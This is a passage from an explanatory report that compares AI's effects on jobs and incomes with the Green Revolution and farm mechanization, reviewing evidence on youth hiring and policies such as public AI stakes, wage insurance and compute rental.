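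Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for a piece of software by 30 percent and its price by 20 percent. Programmers keep all their work only if sales grow by 43 percent, which requires a demand elasticity of about 2. With the elasticity of 0.4 from the grain example, sales would grow by 8 percent and about a quarter of the work would disappear.

Extra sales also depend on prices falling. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with 20 or more employees, two-thirds used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images), and 31 percent of the users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms expected larger gains and moderately fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will get little of the benefit, and there will be few extra sales to offset the lost jobs. They may be wrong,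 though, because on Cochrane's treadmill prices fell only after many farmers had adopted the new technology, and most French firms are still early in that process.

Growing demand for a product doesn't guarantee work for the people who used to make it. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* summarizes research by Acemoglu and another economist, Simon Johnson, on the British cotton industry, which grew from about 1 percent of the economy in the early 1780s to at least 7 percent by 1813. Spinning machines first made yarn cheap, which created more work for weavers using handlooms at home. Then the power loom took over weaving. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25 percent less by 1820, even though people were buying far more cloth.

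Freelance writers may be in a similar position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research, cites a study of one online job platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent four months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation had dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers had risen 24 percent. People probably produce more text than ever, but they need to pay writers for less of it.

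### Who owns the scarce part?

Landowners collected much of the gain from new seeds because nobody could make more good land. A company that uses AI needs a model, electricity and computer chips, and the supplies of these can grow at very different speeds.

AI models are the least like land because copying them costs almost nothing. Some developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their models, though the best of these are some months behind the best private ones. The downloadable models resemble the wheat seed that public institutes gave away. Companies that use them still have to pay for chips and power, just as farmers with free seed still needed water and fertilizer.

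Chips are scarcer. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has lately kept more than half of its revenue as net profit, which looks a lot like rent. But high profits have encouraged Google and Amazon to design their own chips, while high farm rents could never create more land near a canal. A building site with a large grid connection is more like irrigated land, since a new power line can take years to build. Data can be copied, but a company that holds the only records of something can refuse to share them, as some farm-machinery makers have been able to do with harvest records.

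Competition between AI models affects how much of the savings reaches customers. Suppose a law firm charges $100 to review a contract, and $80 of that pays for a lawyer's time. AI halves the time, which saves $40. If several models can do the job, their makers can't charge much more than the cost of running them, perhaps $1, and competition between law firms should pass most of the other $39 to clients. If only one model is good enough, its maker can charge almost $40, and the client will pay about as much as before.

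So far, competition seems to be lowering the price of older AI abilities. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. The newest models have fewer rivals, so their makers can charge more until competitors catch up.

If more income does go to the owners of chips, power and models, the gains will be narrowly shared. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the value of company shares held by households. Land was often very unequally owned too, but small farmers owned some of the land that the new seeds made more valuable, while few office workers own much of what AI makes more valuable.

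### What has happened to jobs so far?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied jobs using US payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

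Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

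The 19 percent gap doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs have disappeared. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18 percent, although all 200 people are working. Some of this shift has probably happened, because total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent. But employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11 percent, so young people did fare worse than older workers.

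It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. Higher interest rates are one alternative, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Another is remote work, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues say doesn't explain their results, though *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which accounting for remote work considerably weakened the apparent effect of AI.

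Studies that find no effect don't settle the matter either. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) rerun two comparisons that had found no clear fall in employment in exposed jobs. They use surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Neither comparison could rule out that employers had cut jobs by as much as workers had saved time, though even cuts that large would have removed only about 2 percent of all work. Meng and Chen also report that young workers fell behind in similar ways around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

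In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not noticeably different from that at other firms. Hiring can fall a lot without any jobs disappearing. If 15 of a firm's 100 workers leave each year, it has to hire 15 to stay the same size, but if only ten leave, it needs to hire a third fewer. Existing workers stay in their jobs, but new graduates find it harder to get one.

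The Canadian evidence is more reassuring. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI, the pandemic recovery, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study of young people reached a similar conclusion, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

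AI has probably slowed the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from other causes. It does not seem to have caused a large fall in total employment anywhere.

### Where would displaced workers go?

Brazilian farm workers displaced by genetically engineered soybeans found jobs in industry, while Americans who lost farm work in the Depression often could only move to poorer land. AI could make it harder to move to other work because it affects many occupations at once, though not equally. HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* cites Statistics Canada figures showing that 65.6 percent of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, compared with 16.3 percent in hotels and restaurants.

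Plenty of jobs are still less exposed to AI, but many of them pay less than office work. In the earlier example, a farm worker who produced $20 of goods a day could move to a factory and produce $30. An office worker who earns $50 an hour and ends up in a restaurant on $20 is worse off. The country may still be better off, because AI now does her old job cheaply and she is producing something else. Nursing and skilled trades pay better than restaurants, but they take training.

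In poorer countries, many people who lose a job turn to informal work, which is outside tax and labor law and usually comes without social insurance. About half of workers in much of Latin America are informal. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modeled an economy in which formal firms use imported AI and informal businesses use only labor. In their model, if formal firms can easily replace workers with AI, cheaper AI pushes more people into informal jobs. If AI mainly makes formal workers more useful, formal employment, wages and investment all grow.

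The model can't show which of these will happen, and it leaves out part of the harm. It assumes that people move freely between formal and informal jobs and earn the same wage in both, so no one loses pay by moving to an informal job. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite 2024 estimates from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that only 2 to 5 percent of the region's jobs were at risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. But AI can do far more now than when those estimates were made.

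Informal workers could also lose income without ever using AI, much like farmers who sold rice but couldn't grow the new varieties. If former clerks start selling food on the street, prices there will fall. Suppose informal output rises by 5 percent while formal output stays the same, and customers don't readily switch between the two (an elasticity of 0.5 in the model's demand formula). The relative price of informal goods then falls by about 9 percent, and the sector's total income falls by about 5 percent, with more people sharing it. If AI makes the formal economy richer, its workers may spend more on street food, which would offset some or all of the loss.

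### From muscle to judgment

Tractors and combines mostly replaced physical power. Plowing alone took about 60 percent of the energy needed to grow wheat, according to an estimate in Deming's *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. Even so, farmers were slow to give up their animals. Practical steam engines existed from 1712 and steam-powered plows from the 1830s, but American farms still had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920.

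Deming thought generative AI was at the steam-engine stage, still too costly and unreliable to be disruptive without further inventions. Early studies found that it raised productivity by 20 to 25 percent on particular tasks, far short of the fourfold rise on American farms after 1930. Deming doubted that ChatGPT could make a competent professional four times as productive in any job.

That was a reasonable view of early chatbots, but AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The tractor is now a better comparison than the steam engine. With an early chatbot, someone still had to do everything before and after each answer, much as corn farmers with a Fordson still needed their horses. An AI agent that plans a job, carries it out and tests the result is more like the Farmall, which could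 do most of the work on a farm.

Deming's caution still holds for the economy as a whole. Saving workers about 2 percent of their time is far short of a fourfold gain, and many offices need someone to check what AI produces.

Farm workers who lost jobs to tractors still had skills that factories wanted, but AI competes with some of the skills office workers would take to a new job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be written down and taught in school. Employment had grown faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. The new seeds in India had the opposite effect, making schooling more valuable to farmers. The decline in young people's employment may also cause trouble later, because people get that practice in junior jobs.

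AI can help beginners and still lead employers to hire fewer of them. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains for the least experienced. If each customer service worker handles 15 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 13 percent fewer workers.

### Decades or years?

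American farmers took decades to switch to tractors, but AI is spreading faster at work. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of Canadian workers who used generative AI rose from 17 percent in September 2024 to 30 percent in July 2025. Comparing adoption rates exaggerates the difference, because someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, while a farmer had to buy a tractor to be counted.

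Slow change is easier on workers because much of it can happen as people retire. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent of an occupation retires each year, so it can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job. The number of American farm workers fell only a little faster than that between 1930 and 1960, by roughly 3 percent a year. But when employers shrink an occupation by not hiring, they shut out young people, who then need good jobs elsewhere.

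Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* describes a study by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar that compared two earlier technological transitions, using American census data on men from the late nineteenth century to 2019. Factories in the early twentieth century could use skills that people already had from farm and manual work, so workers of all ages moved into them quickly and inequality didn't widen. Computers and the internet required skills that many older workers lacked. That transition was slower and less equal, and it favored the young.

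Adão and his colleagues think it is too early to say which of the two transitions AI will resemble. The payroll data don't fit either pattern well. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, which suggests a quick transition like the one in factories, but so far young workers are the ones who have fallen behind.

Automating work faster can do harm even if the final amount of automation is the same. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models a country where AI eventually automates 35 percent of work and has already automated a tenth of that at the start. Displaced workers have to retrain before they can take another job, and the country can retrain and place only about 2.6 percent of its workforce a year. When more people than that lose their jobs, a queue forms, and some of those waiting leave the labor force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

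| | Slower transition | Faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years for adoption to rise from 10 to 90 percent | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workforce displaced in the peak year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same, as a share of the whole workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Even the slower transition is fast compared with the one in farming, whose share of American jobs fell by only about half a percentage point a year between 1930 and 1960.

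The faster transition brings the benefits of AI sooner, but in the model it is worth the extra harm only if AI's remaining productivity gain is at least 7.2 percent. That threshold includes the value of free time to people who stop working. If only economic output counts, the threshold is 12 percent. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with OECD estimates that imply gains of about 4 to 9 percent, so it is unclear whether the faster transition is worthwhile. If the country could retrain twice as many people, the 7.2 percent threshold would fall to 3.4 percent, and even the lower OECD estimate would be enough.

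Employers have little reason to slow down for the sake of displaced workers in the queue, because they don't pay for the longer waits they cause. In the model, each extra worker who loses a job at the peak of the slower transition makes everyone behind her wait longer, which costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

The 8 percent figure comes from a 2024 survey of Americans who had lost their jobs, but nobody has measured how many people a country can retrain in a year. The 35 percent share of work automated by AI is an assumption, and lowering it to 25 percent would reduce the 7.2 percent threshold to 3.8 percent. The model covers people who lose a job, while the current evidence is mostly about young people who never get one. These young people may not qualify for unemployment insurance, and they have no previous job to show an employer.

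### Will there still be work that only people can do?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what it can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and more open-ended ones. The farm record gives some support to their view on the pace of change. In Telangana, for example, few farmers had taken up the cheap drum seeder, because it meant learning a new way to manage their fields.

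Some economists expect AI to eventually replace most human labor. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo worked out what would happen if computers could do all economically valuable work. In the long run, a person's wage would depend on the cost of the computing needed to do the same job. If an hour of an accountant's work took $5 of computing, a client would have no reason to pay an accountant much more than $5 for it. People might still work, but wages would shrink toward zero as a share of national income.

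These views are less opposed than they sound, because slow institutions could delay the replacement of labor without preventing it. The farm record is useful evidence about the pace of change but weak evidence about the end point, since people who left farming, unlike horses, could always take up work that tractors couldn't do. If AI learns each new job as quickly as people do, retraining won't help for long. Workers would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Mississippi planters had to replace the families who left after the 1927 flood, but an employer whose AI could do every job would not need to replace workers who left.

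## Which policies for sharing AI's gains does the farm record support?

Governments have adopted few policies for sharing AI's gains, but politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed many. Most resemble something that governments tried on farms, such as giving away seed or breaking up estates. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, warn against using history as a checklist, because nobody can predict what a new technology will require. In the United States, for instance, disability insurance became one of the main supports for people who lost factory jobs, though Congress created it for other reasons.

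### Free models and local adaptation

In a 2020 Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu called for "a Green Revolution for AI." He argued that a few companies in rich countries and China were building AI mainly to automate work, which makes little sense where labor is cheap and capital is scarce. In his view, poor countries would gain more from AI that helps teachers, health workers and farmers do their jobs better. He wanted developing countries to set their own goals for AI, with money from bodies such as the United Nations, much as he thought they had done with seeds.

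Acemoglu gives developing countries too much credit for the early breeding. He attributes IR8 to two Indian scientists, but the American breeder Peter Jennings made the cross that produced it, and one of the two Indians, Gurdev Khush, joined IRRI only after IR8 was released. Developing countries did lead in adapting the seeds to local conditions. India had enough scientists to do this, while much of Africa had too few and got less from the same international centers. India and these African countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only fairly good evidence that free technology helps most where local experts can adapt it.

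India's monsoon forecasts, which combined free foreign AI models with Indian rainfall records, fit this pattern. Some public institutions now build models too. In 2025, for example, Swiss universities released Apertus, a free model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages.

The best free models come from companies, which can stop releasing them at any time. A user can keep an old model, as a farmer can save seed, but it will fall behind newer ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that the most efficient solution is for governments or donors to pay for new technology and put it in the public domain. They would also let developing countries use patented inventions for free, since inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. Vickers and Ziebarth go further and suggest that poor countries may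 have to override some Western intellectual property rights. These last two measures would do little for AI, because a company can keep a model secret instead of patenting it, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge.

Some economists want governments to influence what AI companies build as well as who can use it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes proposals for AI that would create work, such as tools that let schools offer more individual teaching. The type of technology mattered on farms, since new seeds added work in Laguna while tractors removed it. But an AI model has more varied uses than a seed. The same model can coach a new employee or replace her, so a government that pays for AI research has less control over its effect on jobs than one that pays for plant breeding.

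### Renting computing power

A company that can't afford AI chips can rent them by the hour, as a small farmer can hire a tractor. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 a year, including electricity and its share of the building, and runs for 8,000 hours. Its owner can cover the cost by charging $2.50 an hour, and a clinic that needs 200 hours pays $500.

OpenAI argued in an April 2026 policy paper that access to AI should be as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Some governments already help with the cost of computing. India rents chips to startups and researchers for about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. In 2025 California passed a law to plan a public computing center called CalCompute, but the law didn't fund its construction.

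There is strong evidence from Asia that renting machines lets small farms keep up with large ones, because it worked in several countries and with different machines. It worked partly because many people owned machines, so a Bangladeshi farmer who thought one neighbor charged too much for plowing could often hire another. But a few large companies own much of the world's rentable computing power, so public computing would probably help most where users have little choice of supplier.

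Cheap computing would do little for workers whom AI replaces, and it could make things worse for them, as rented drum seeders did for the workers who transplanted rice in Telangana.

### Ending tax breaks for automation

American companies can deduct the full cost of AI equipment from their taxable income in the year they buy it, but they face limits on what they can deduct for training workers. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center proposes letting companies deduct all job-related training immediately too. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes her plan among others the company thought worth studying. Brookings reports that the 2026 debate included proposals to stop the tax code from speeding up automation, but Congress made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent in 2025.

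The tax advantage is much smaller than the one Pakistani landowners got on tractors. A company that buys $1 million of servers and pays tax at 21 percent saves $210,000 at once. If it had to spread the deduction over five years, the saving would be worth about $181,000 today, assuming an 8 percent return on other investments. The immediate deduction is worth about 3 percent of the price. Employers also pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages but not on software. A worker with a salary of $100,000 costs her employer $107,650, so replacing her with a $104,000 AI system would save the company money even though the system costs more than her salary.

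Together these advantages come to roughly a tenth of the cost, while cheap credit and an overvalued currency hid about 60 percent in the earlier tractor example. The farm evidence against subsidizing labor-saving machines is strong where workers have few other job options. But ending a small subsidy changes decisions only where AI is barely cheaper than people, so it wouldn't save jobs that AI can do at half the cost.

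Governments could also tax AI directly. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood have suggested studying a tax on tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process and that companies usually charge for. Such a tax would apply both to AI that helps workers and to AI that replaces them, like taxing seeds and tractors at the same rate. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's output, Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on computing hardware might work better.

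### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of the stock in large AI companies. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent of its value each year.

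The idea has some support outside the left. President Trump told reporters that he liked the thought of making the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that the White House had released no details by July, and that companies might challenge the Sanders bill in court as unconstitutional.

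The table shows what a 5 percent payout would give each of about 340 million people.

| Public stake in the companies the bill covers | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |
| 50 percent, if share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | About $500 |
| 5 percent | $0.7 trillion | About $100 |

A payment of $1,000 would use up the whole payout, though Sanders also wants some of that money to help pay for health care, education and housing. His summary claims that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the loss and the government would not. The government would get the shares for free, so it wouldn't lose money it had spent, but people's payments would shrink.

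The fund would also need cash. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its 50 percent stake would fall to about 25 percent after 14 years, and its share of the votes would fall too.

Land reform is the closest farm parallel to a public fund, because it also changed who owned the scarce input. The evidence that it protected Philippine tenants' incomes is only suggestive, because it comes from a few villages. Unlike a public fund, which would pay everyone, the reform left out laborers without a tenancy.

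Many Indian landowners got around land ceilings by putting land in relatives' names, and AI companies may look for ways around a tax too. Sanders's bill has rules against moving a company abroad to escape the tax, and it requires large buyers of AI to report their purchases. But it would take half the stock of a company with $200 million in AI sales and nothing from one with $199 million, so some companies would have good reason to stop growing or to sell themselves to a larger one.

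### Would investors stop investing?

Land existed before landlords owned it, but investors still have to pay for most of the AI systems that companies will use in ten years. Critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) say the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad.

Suppose investors can put $100 million into a startup that has a one in ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. They would get back $150 million on average, so they invest. If the government takes half of what a successful startup is worth, they would get back only $75 million on average, so they don't invest. But if the government pays half of the $100 million in return for half the shares, the investors put in $50 million, get back $75 million on average, and go ahead.

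Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal is closer to the second arrangement. Companies would give shares to a public fund in return for government aid or when they build on publicly funded research. Britain's £500 million AI fund, which started in 2026, also pays for its stakes in domestic startups.

Supporters of a larger transfer can reply that much of AI companies' value comes from past spending, which a tax can't discourage. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that governments can tax windfall gains with little harm, because the winners did nothing to earn them. This is a good argument for taxing existing profits but a weaker one for taxing companies that are still building, and the Congressional Research Service expects AI investment in the United States to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026. The bill, as posted on the U.S. Senate website, also taxes shares that covered companies issue later,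 including those they give to employees. Raising money for the next data center would therefore cost more, even though Sanders calls the tax a one-time measure.

An ordinary tax on profits would raise money without giving the government a vote. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's April paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, but that neither Trump nor the Republican Congress seemed eager to regulate AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as a starting point for discussion.

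### Could the companies already ahead capture the policy?

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would distort companies' incentives. Another article from the group warns that public stakes could protect the leading firms from competitors. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may even welcome public stakes as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

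Farm policy gives this worry some support. Landowners controlled the New Deal cotton contracts, and Indian farmers defended their price guarantees. A fund that paid every American $1,000 a year could give them all a similar reason to defend AI companies' profits. If a new safety rule reduced the companies' value by a fifth, each person would lose about $200 a year.

Defenders of public ownership think it could be good for politics. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook its "civic dividends." Sanders's commissioners would also have a legal duty to promote safety, fair competition and workers' welfare. That duty helps only if the commissioners are independent, and the farm evidence suggests that who enforces a rule matters as much as its content. Making the fund's shares nonvoting would reduce the conflict, but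 it would also remove the public's say in what the companies do.

### Jobs, wage insurance and retraining

Korinek and Stiglitz would create jobs before offering everyone a basic income. They see plenty of useful work in caring for children and the elderly, building infrastructure and cutting pollution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for taxing AI companies or capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the need for workers (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026).

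The strongest farm evidence for public jobs comes from the trial in Andhra Pradesh, where better-run workfare raised private pay and hiring. But it worked because the public wage was close to what landowners paid. A public job at $20 an hour wouldn't force employers to raise the pay of office workers who earn $50. It would help restaurant workers more, by keeping former office workers from competing for their jobs and pushing down their wages.

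Wage insurance pays people who take a worse job part of what they have lost. An American program for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the loss, up to $10,000. A worker who goes from $80,000 a year to $50,000 loses $60,000 over two years, so under that formula she would get $10,000. The program also had an income limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. The argument for wage insurance is that it gets people back to work sooner. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites American research in which it paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

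No farm program tested wage insurance. The closest evidence comes from Brazil, the Philippines and the United States, where losing farm work did much less harm when other jobs were available. This is one of the best-supported findings in the farm record. It favors any policy that helps people get good jobs, but such policies can't do much when there are few jobs, as in the Depression.

The amount of help matters too. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have proposed an "Automation Adjustment Assistance" program that could start at about $700 million a year and would grow with the number of displaced workers. In Levy Yeyati's slower scenario, 2.6 percent of workers lose their jobs in the worst year, which would be about 4.4 million Americans. The program's starting budget would provide about $160 for each of them.

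American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposes paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee they take on. The same $700 million would pay for 70,000 trainees for a year. This proposal comes closest to addressing the harm researchers have found, which is that companies are hiring fewer young people. Wage insurance can't help young people who have never had a job. Employers might claim the money for people they would have hired anyway, but Anthropic's review of the evidence found that training tied to particular employers and industries had worked better than traditional government retraining.

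Anthropic also wants every American to have an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At a 5 percent annual return, $1,000 put into a baby's account would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. The company accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

### When should help start?

OpenAI has proposed safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Anthropic's framework matches policies to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and higher than any past peak. Fortune (2026) reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in June.

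An automatic trigger would avoid waiting for Congress, but unemployment could be the wrong measure to base it on. The transplanters in Telangana lost pay and days of work without becoming unemployed in the usual sense, and unemployment figures leave out graduates who give up looking for work. Anthropic says governments should also track wages, underemployment and the share of people in work or looking for it. A trigger based on hiring of people under 25 might react sooner, though it could go off in an ordinary recession.

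### Slowing adoption

If unemployment reached around 10 percent, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to control how quickly companies replace workers with AI. It wants the rules to apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. It also suggests tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them, but warns that the credits can keep weak firms in business and attract fraud.

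Employers can get around a policy meant to help workers. When the bracero program ended, growers bought machines or planted less instead of raising pay. The evidence is strong because it comes from comparing wages across states, but it applies less directly to AI because the policy restricted workers rather than machines.

Companies that couldn't replace workers with AI would also look for other ways to cut costs. A rule against layoffs would protect current employees but not new graduates, because a company could shrink by not hiring. If 10 percent of its workers leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have less than half its original workforce after seven years. A company might also buy the work from a country without the rule, much as Americans can buy imported tomatoes.

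Farm laborers in England slowed the spread of threshing machines through the Swing riots, but historians know more about the delay than about its effect on wages. Levy Yeyati's model offers a better argument for slowing AI, though its results depend heavily on how many people a country can retrain each year.

### Countries that own little of the technology

A country whose exports rely on cheap labor can lose from AI even if the world as a whole gains. Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a model in which a new technology lets companies use more capital and less labor. Suppose world income rises from 100 to 115, while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 50. Labor's income drops from 60 to 57.5, and capital's rises from 40 to 57.5. Owners of capital gain seven times as much as workers lose, so within one country the government could tax the owners, compensate the workers, and leave everyone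 better off. But a country that has only labor to sell can't tax owners who live abroad.

In the long run, higher profits should lead to more investment, which could raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers eventually gain if labor is the only thing the economy can't make more of. If land or another natural resource is also scarce, its owners may get the gains instead, as landowners often did with the new seeds.

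The farm record gives reasonable but incomplete evidence that productivity gains in some countries cause losses in others. Cheaper grain hurt farmers without suitable seeds but helped people who bought food. Cheaper AI services could similarly hurt call center workers in a country such as the Philippines while helping people there who buy those services.

Taxing foreign AI companies is difficult because they can report their profits in countries with low taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz would instead divide a company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit and has 0.1 percent of its sales and 2 percent of its workers in Kenya. Kenya could tax $10 million of that profit under a formula based on sales, or $200 million under one based on workers. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage poor countries.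 Rich countries also have little reason to agree to a generous formula. More than 130 countries backed a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that developing countries set up a joint authority to police competition, since many AI companies are worth more than a small country produces in a year. Governments could also spend on labor-intensive work such as road building and expand advice for farmers. These domestic measures don't depend on foreign cooperation, but they need tax revenue, which poor countries find hard to raise.

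Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that rich countries would send money abroad to compensate the losers, but argue that sharing the gains would be in rich countries' own interest because it could prevent a backlash against globalization. The Green Revolution is a partial precedent, since fear of peasant revolts was one reason American foundations paid for seeds and gave them away.
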